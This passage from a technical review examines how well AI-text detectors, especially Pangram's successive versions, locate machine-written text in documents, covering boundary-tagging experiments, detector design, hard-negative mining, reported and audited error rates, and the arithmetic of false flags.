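Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a token tagger that combines DeBERTa-v3, a recurrent network and a CRF on texts with filled gaps. They scored it by boundary F1, which counts a predicted boundary as correct if it is within one sentence of a true one.

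| Machine text | Boundary F1 | Texts with no predicted boundary | Average number predicted | Average true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 15–35% | 0.004 | 71% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Last 50–75% | 0.341 | 31% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 15–35%, scattered | 0.373 | 24% | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 50–75%, scattered | 0.464 | 3% | 2.6 | 5.6 |

The tagger was trained on texts with filled gaps and tested on texts with machine-written endings. The figures 0.341 and 0.004 compare long and short endings, so the difference between them doesn't measure transfer to new conditions.

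Yang and colleagues conclude that the tagger misses the change of author altogether when the machine-written ending is short. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the tagger found many of the boundaries of the scattered passages in the third row, which are even shorter since the same amount of machine text is split into two or three pieces. Having more true boundaries makes a match by chance more likely, but it wouldn't explain why the tagger so often predicted no boundaries at all for the short endings.

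A simpler possibility is that the tagger never processed the ends of the texts. The texts average about 1,200 characters, so if each character became one token, a limit of 512 tokens would cover only about the first 40%. A machine-written passage in the last 15–35% would then always fall beyond the limit, while one that fills the last 50–75% would often begin within it.

This would also explain two odd results in the second row. The tagger predicted more boundaries than there were, which would happen if its labels switched back to human where its input ended. Its sentence labels also agreed with the true ones no better than chance, even though it often found the boundary. Yang and colleagues describe overlapping windows for their document-level detectors but not for this tagger. If the tagger did lose the ends of the texts, the 0.004 reflects a processing error rather than a weakness of token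 tagging.

The tagger was also at a disadvantage because DeBERTa-v3 was pretrained on English text and the benchmark is Chinese. Li and colleagues' change-point method, which Yang and colleagues tested on the same texts, failed because it predicted about four boundaries per text, whether the text had one boundary or more than five. Its boundary F1 was therefore about 0.17 for single endings and 0.40 for scattered passages.

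### Gradual revision

Bsharat and colleagues tested existing taggers on OpAI-Bench, their corpus of human documents that a model edits in eight rounds. Any word a tagger marks as machine-written in the unedited version is a false positive. Every word in the last version counts as machine-written, so accuracy there equals recall.

The table gives both rates for two taggers that were not trained on the corpus. DAMASHA labels words, while GenAI-Sentence, which uses DeBERTa and a CRF, converts its token tags into sentence labels.

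| Domain | DAMASHA: human words marked | DAMASHA: machine words caught | GenAI-Sentence: human sentences marked | GenAI-Sentence: machine sentences caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 11% | 43% | 48% | 76% |
| Government reports | 21% | 33% | 79% | 80% |
| News | 1% | 8% | 69% | 69% |
| Scientific abstracts | 17% | 35% | 75% | 92% |

On news, GenAI-Sentence marked human and machine sentences equally often, so its labels contained no information about authorship. DAMASHA marked almost nothing in the same articles. DAMASHA's best version had labelled 98% of tokens correctly in its developers' tests, but those tests used different domains, different generators and a different labelling rule, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these changes. The whole-sentence labelling rule makes the task particularly hard.

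Detection improved unevenly as the model edited more sentences. On essays, DAMASHA's F1 for machine words rose to 38% when the model had edited 40% of the sentences, fell to 31% at 50%, the round in which the model shortens sentences, and then rose to 49% at 60%.

Shortening reduces the machine-written share of the text, which itself lowers F1, so part of the dip could be an artefact. The published accuracy and F1 give an estimate of recall if we assume that shortened sentences keep about 70% of their words, the middle of the range specified in the prompt. Estimated recall also dips, at roughly 30%, 23% and 38% for the three rounds, so the smaller machine-written share does not fully explain the dip in F1.

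Bsharat and colleagues confirmed the effect for sentence labels by keeping the amount of editing fixed and varying only the type. Shortened sentences were generally harder to detect than expanded ones. This makes sense because a model that shortens a sentence mostly deletes words, leaving largely the person's own wording, while a model that expands one has to add words of its own. The dip was smaller but still there when the model edited the original for each version instead of re-editing its earlier changes.

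The same estimate suggests that DAMASHA also marked more of the remaining human words as machine-written as the model edited more sentences. On essays, the share rose from 11% in untouched texts to about 20% when the model had edited 40% of the sentences, and to about a third at 75%. At 75%, the tagger caught a little under half of the machine words, so its marks are only a weak guide to who wrote a particular sentence.

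DAMASHA's CRF may be partly responsible, because it discourages frequent label changes. By this stage, most human sentences have machine-written neighbours, so separating them requires many such changes.

### Which changes cost the most

The experiments use different detectors and measures, so only large differences between their results mean much.

| What changed | Detector | Effect on AUC |
|---|---|---|
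| Temperature, between 0.3 and 0.9 | Token tagger trained on Yelp reviews | At most 0.035 for any type of text |
| Random switches instead of regular blocks | Same tagger | Average rose from 0.80 to 0.81 |
| Corpus and generator, from HC3 to ELI5 or the reverse | Five document-level encoders | Fell by 0.025 to 0.115 |
| Light polishing instead of continuation | BLOOMZ-3B, document-level | Fell from 0.98 to 0.67 |
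| Recorded sessions with GPT-3 instead of constructed texts | Token tagger trained on Yelp reviews | Fell from about 0.80 to 0.49 |

The two largest losses occurred when the model contributed to the text in a different way, though in CoAuthor the generator also changed. Temperature mattered least, but that test used only one generator.

The effect of a new corpus looks moderate in this table because AUC does not depend on the classification threshold. RoBERTa's AUC fell by only 0.025 between HC3 and ELI5, but its accuracy fell from 97% to 80%, almost entirely because it flagged more human-written text as AI-generated.

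## Audits of detectors in use

Audits test the products that teachers, editors and publishers rely on, usually with text from recent generators, whereas most of the detectors in the controlled experiments were built for a single study. Much of the recent evidence concerns Pangram, whose partners include the newsletter platform Substack and the ratings company NewsGuard, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports that Pangram's monthly users rose from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 a year later.

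An auditor usually doesn't know which texts a company used to train its detector. If the training data included a blog post from 2015 and the detector labels that post human in an audit, the detector may have memorised the post. Companies also update their detectors without notice, so a result applies only to the version the auditor tested. Auditors rarely know who wrote each word of a document that mixes human and AI text. They know that a person wrote an essay from 2019 or that a model wrote a given passage, so they can check the verdict on a whole text but not the labels inside a mixed one.

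In March 2026, Pangram released open-weight versions of an earlier detector, along with its training set of edited texts. Researchers can study the release and retrain the models, but customers now use a different product.

### How Pangram 4 labels a document

Pangram 4, released on 29 July 2026, labels every token using a decoder rather than an encoder. Utomo (2026), in *Pangram 4*, describes the design from the company's model card. The company does not name the decoder, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that passes each token through only some of its sub-networks. Pangram fine-tuned it for four days on eight Nvidia H100 chips with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the original weights.

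The system processes a document in five steps:

1. It splits the document into overlapping windows of 512 tokens.
2. It feeds each window into the decoder twice, one copy after the other.
3. Four linear classifiers, called heads, use the resulting vectors. One gives every token a probability of being human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. Another places the whole window on a 15-level scale of AI involvement, and a third estimates whether the window has mixed authorship.
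4. The system averages the predictions for tokens in more than one window. A CRF then combines the outputs of these three heads and picks the best sequence of labels for the whole document.
5. The tokens in each sentence vote on its label, and a marked passage has to be at least about two sentences long.

The fourth head estimates whether someone has deliberately disguised machine text, and its output does not affect the other labels.

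The repetition in step 2 makes up for the main weakness of a decoder as a tagger. A decoder processes text from left to right, so in "The lake was luminous", its vector for "The" contains nothing about "luminous". In the second copy of the sentence, the vector for "The" can reflect every word because the whole first copy precedes it. Each token in the second copy therefore has context on both sides, as it would in an encoder, but the model has to process twice as many tokens.

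The voting in step 5 makes the output much coarser than the token labels, because it discards the labels on any machine-written phrase that fills less than half of its sentence. Customers receive passages with labels and scores, so an outside researcher can't easily test the token head.

A further rule turns the passage labels into a verdict on the document. The verdict is "human" if at least 90% of the characters are in human passages, "AI" if at least 80% are in AI-generated ones, and "mixed" otherwise. Suppose a model wrote two of an essay's 20 equally long sentences. With perfect labels, 90% of the essay would be in human passages, so the verdict would be "human". A test that records only verdicts would show the same result whether the detector found or missed those two sentences.

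Users can also misread the score for each passage, which is the probability of "AI-generated" plus half the probability of "AI-assisted". A score of 0.62 could mean a 62% chance that the passage is AI-generated and a 38% chance that it is human, or 30% AI-generated, 64% AI-assisted and 6% human. The detector also reports high, medium or low confidence, but according to the model card, this is not a calibrated probability.

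### Hard-negative mining

A detector that is already 99% accurate on human text learns little from more human text chosen at random, because it gets 99 of every 100 new examples right. Pangram gives a similar reason for developing its training method: the initial dataset did not contain enough signal to go from 99% accuracy to 99.999%. The method, which the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* calls hard-negative mining with synthetic mirrors, concentrates on the mistakes:

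1. Train a detector on human texts and machine texts.
2. Run it on a large stock of other human texts and collect the ones it wrongly flags. These are the hard negatives, "negative" being the human class.
3. Have a language model write a mirror of each one, with the same topic and a similar length.
4. Add both sets to the training data, train again and repeat.

The mirrors keep the detector from learning a new shortcut. Suppose it wrongly flags 500 formulaic hotel reviews as machine-written. If the company added only those reviews to the training data, the next version could learn to label hotel reviews as human. Adding 500 machine-written hotel reviews as well forces it to rely on differences in the writing.

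Each round of hard-negative mining needs more human text than the last. At a false positive rate of 1%, a company needs 100,000 human texts to find 1,000 hard negatives. At 0.01%, it needs 10 million. The method therefore suits kinds of writing that exist in huge quantities, and false positives may stay more common in other kinds. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the model card for an earlier version, gives a false positive rate of 0.01% for long creative writing and 0.49% for poetry. The rate may be higher for poetry because poems are scarcer, but they also differ from ordinary prose in other ways.

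The same idea works for machine texts that a detector misses. In *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025) searched RAID's training set for the machine texts on which the detector made the largest errors, then retrained it on those texts and their human counterparts.

### The company's own figures

Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, report a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a false negative rate (the share of machine texts missed) of 0.3396%. The counts behind these rates, as Utomo gives them, are:

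| Texts | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, English web pages | 1,000,000 | 41 | 0.0041% |
| Human, web pages in 104 languages | 996,273 | 14 | 0.0014% |
| Machine, English, from 26 generators | 519,993 | 1,766 | 0.3396% |

These are document-level results. A "mixed" verdict on a text with one author counts as an error, which makes the test stricter. Pangram 3.3.2 missed 1.99% of the same English machine texts, about six times as many as the new version.

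*Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.0032% to 0.0050% for the English false positive rate. The usual calculation, based on only 41 errors, gives a slightly wider interval of 0.0029% to 0.0056%. Both intervals put the rate on this kind of text below 0.006%. The rate does not cover texts under 50 words, which the detector does not accept, and the model card warns of more errors on source code, reference lists, technical manuals and templated writing.

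The report's AUC of 0.9916 is too low to be consistent with the two error rates. A detector that catches 99.66% of machine texts while flagging 0.0041% of human ones must have an AUC of at least 0.9965 on those texts. The AUC was presumably calculated on other texts, or from a score other than the one used for the verdict.

In languages other than English, Pangram 4 misses more machine text (1.24% overall and 5.3% in Urdu) but wrongly flags less human text. This would fit a detector whose scores are generally lower outside English but whose threshold stays the same. Utomo's table lists 23,578 misses among 190,149 texts, which would be 12.4%, not 1.24%. No single language has a rate that high, so one of the two counts is probably wrong by a factor of ten.

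The company reports that 55% of heavily AI-edited essays now get the verdict "mixed", up from 5.5%. The other 45% still get a verdict that suggests a single author. The detector called 0.01% of human student writing polished by Grammarly, Apple Intelligence or Gemini fully AI-generated, down from 0.18%. These figures don't measure whether the detector marked the right sentences. Glickenhaus and colleagues also report progress on finding boundaries and on detecting AI assistance scattered through a text, which do test labels inside documents.

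Kharisma points out that Pangram 4 scored below Pangram 3 on every part of the DetectRL benchmark. On one part, Pangram 4's F1 was 96.9%, compared with 99.75% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. An encoder can therefore still beat a much larger commercial detector on a benchmark, at least when the encoder's training texts resemble the test texts. Some of the gap might also come from wrong labels, which Shill and Nandi found in other parts of DetectRL.

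### What outsiders have measured

Every outside test described here scores whole documents, and none compares Pangram's labels with the known author of each token or sentence. Most also used version 3, which *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes as a sequence classifier that gives one label to each window rather than to each token.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested an earlier version of Pangram, two other commercial products and an open RoBERTa detector. The study used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and counterparts written by GPT-4.1, two Claude 4 models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Pangram's false positive rate was about 0.1%, compared with 0.2% for Originality.ai and 0.7% for GPTZero. All three commercial products were less accurate on passages under 50 words. The RoBERTa detector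 often performed close to chance, according to Chicago Booth's summary of the study. The commercial products had different training data, so RoBERTa's poor result is weak evidence about encoders in general.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested Pangram 3.3.2, the version available in June 2026, on 495 passages by 99 well-known writers, all from before 2022, and on passages generated by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram flagged none of the human passages and caught all 297 machine passages written from a plain prompt. When the models imitated a particular author's style, it missed 30 of 297 passages, or 10%. It missed 25% of the imitations of scientific writing, and 48% of the 33 that Gemini wrote, though that is a small sample.

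Pangram labelled 12 of the 30 missed passages "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a failure because a model had written the whole passage. For a teacher who would follow up a "mixed" verdict, the practical miss rate was 6%. All the human passages came from published authors, so some may have been in Pangram's training data. The test doesn't show how often the detector flags writing by students or by people using a second language.

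Desai and colleagues' study of November 2026 is the largest test of Pangram outside the company's own reports, though one of its authors works there. It compared Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose models not specially trained for the task. Each model received one document and a prompt asking what share of the wording and of the ideas came from AI, and the study counted a share of at least 0.5 as AI.

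Pangram 4.1 missed about 3% of the fully machine-written texts, roughly nine times the rate the company reports for Pangram 4. The threshold used was 0.5, which is more lenient than the 80% the product requires for an "AI" verdict, so a strict threshold can't explain the gap. The benchmarks contain different kinds of text from many sources, and some are probably harder than the company's test set.

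The general-purpose models have improved quickly at judging wording. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) was 55% accurate, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. Desai and colleagues also checked whether models used dates as a shortcut. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a date before 2022. But changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered at most four verdicts on wording for each of the three strongest models they checked, so dates were rarely decisive. These models quote passages as evidence, but they don't label every token either.

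A detector that produces no false positives in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. If its true rate is p, the chance of no false positives on n human texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is a reasonable upper limit for the rate. The table includes a smaller audit, *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, in which a professor checked old class assignments.

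| Test | Version | Human texts wrongly flagged | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Earlier version | About 2 of 1,992 | 0.32% |
| Class assignments | Not stated | 0 of 278 | 1.1% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0.6% |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 0.03% |

The lowest of these limits is about eight times the company's figure of 0.0041%. Kharisma calculates that confirming that figure would take about 73,000 human texts if the detector made no errors. This estimate is optimistic, because a detector with exactly that rate would average three errors on that many texts. If the texts were as long as those in Desai and colleagues' study, checking all 73,000 would cost about $27,000 at Pangram's standard price.

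The limits also assume that errors are independent, but Epoch AI used five passages from each of 99 authors. If the detector tends to flag everything by certain authors, those 495 passages are weaker evidence than 495 passages by different authors would be.

However, Pangram 4.1 was 96% accurate on the stories in the 860-document sample that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. If the sample included all 50 such stories that Rajendhran and colleagues collected, Pangram wrongly flagged two. The writers worked from machine outlines, which may have influenced their wording, so the false positive rate for ordinary human writing is probably much lower.

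Results for one product don't carry over to others. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a test on ten articles from 2020 to 2022. Pangram flagged none of them, while Sidekicker labelled all ten mostly AI-generated.

### New generators and new versions

Pangram reports no clear link between a generator's release date and how often Pangram 4 misses its text. The miss rate ranges from 0.130% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.605% for Grok 4.3. David's detectors often did far worse on newer OpenAI models, but David kept each detector's training data fixed, while Pangram keeps adding text from the latest generators. Pangram's result therefore suggests that a detector can learn new generators about as well as old ones. It doesn't measure how well a detector transfers to generators it hasn't trained on.

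Claude Haiku 4.5 is the easiest of 26 generators for Pangram 4 to detect, but it was the hardest of the three for Lu and colleagues' tagger, which was trained only on GPT-5-nano's reviews. The two detectors performed different tasks, but the results still show that how hard a generator is to detect depends on the detector and its training.

Pangram has published one direct test of transfer. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the company generated 1,141 texts with it. Pangram's detector, which had not yet been trained on any GPT-5.4 output, identified 1,135 of them (99.5%) as AI-generated. The training data presumably included text from earlier OpenAI models, so the test measures transfer within a model family, on prompts that the company chose.

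*Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, February 2026) responded to users' reports that Pangram's detector had missed text by Claude Opus 4.6. The company regenerated its training data to fix this. In May, Thai announced another update because the detector was labelling text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. The model card for that update lists better recall on "GPT 5.4+", a model family whose detection had seemed almost solved in the company's first test. A commercial detector's accuracy on new generators therefore depends partly on how quickly the company retrains it.

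Kharisma also cites a study by a team affiliated with Carnegie Mellon University, in which detectors tended to classify text from base models as human-written but flagged text from the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. This supports the idea that instruction training creates much of the style that generators share and detectors learn. If so, a detector that works on every popular chatbot could still fail on a model without that training.

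### Mixed verdicts and changing context

The low false positive rates count only "AI" verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely called these essays AI-written, but counting "mixed" verdicts as well made Pangram's false positive rate much higher. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting lower-confidence verdicts raised the rate about tenfold.

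Application essays are an especially informative test because they are usually private, so they are unlikely to have been in the training data. A "mixed" verdict on a human essay means that the detector attributed some of the writing to a model, so a reader who acts on marked passages faces more false alarms than the headline rate implies.

In a test by the journal *Nature*, an AI-polished article scored 96% AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pangram's claim that it calls only 0.01% of polished student writing fully AI-generated, because one article can't establish a rate and the company's test used particular editing tools. The score could be right if every rewritten sentence counts as machine-written, but a single percentage doesn't show whether the detector located the changes.

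A detector can label the same words differently depending on the surrounding text. deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, describes a 5,000-word essay that he says he wrote without AI. Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words 100% AI-written when he submitted it alone, but labelled the entire essay, including that section, 100% human. When he split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled some of them human.

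deBoer published this ten days before the release of Pangram 4, so it concerns an earlier version. The new model card still warns that part of a text may get a different prediction when a user submits it separately. Some change is reasonable, since context is evidence, but the author of the section stayed the same, so at least one verdict was wrong. Auditors could use this to test passage labels without knowing who wrote them: submit the same passage in several surroundings and count how often its label changes.

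### How many flags are wrong

Someone who receives a flag needs a different number from the false positive rate: the share of flagged texts that are human. This depends on how common machine text is. If a share π of the texts is machine-written, the detector has recall r and its false positive rate is f, then

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + πr]

*Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* reports that Pangram flagged 42% of the sampled responses to class assignments in autumn 2025 and 6% in spring 2026. If we assume these are the true shares, they give two realistic values for π. The table shows the results for each value when a detector with a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 1% is applied to 10,000 texts.

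| | 42% machine-written | 6% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts flagged | 4,074 of 4,200 | 582 of 600 |
| Human texts flagged | 58 of 5,800 | 94 of 9,400 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 1.4% | 13.9% |

The two columns show that the same detector's flags are ten times as likely to be wrong when machine text is rare. With the company's false positive rate of 0.0041%, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be wrong even if only 6% of the text were machine-written. At the upper limit from Desai and colleagues' study, about one in 200 would be wrong.

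Checking more passages in a paper raises the chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly marks each human passage with a probability of 0.1%, about 5% of fully human papers with 50 passages would have at least one marked passage. Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that Pangram marked at least one passage in 12.4% of the 2025 biomedical papers analysed. The same study found very few marked passages in papers from earlier years, which suggests that false alarms explain little of the 12.4%.

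Errors also add up for individual writers. An academic quoted by Kharisma estimates that a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work during a degree. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector would wrongly flag 5–10% of honest students at least once, and even at 0.0041% it would flag 2–4%. These figures assume that errors are independent. If the detector reacts to a person's style, it will flag fewer students but flag them repeatedly, so several flags against one student may be little stronger evidence than one.
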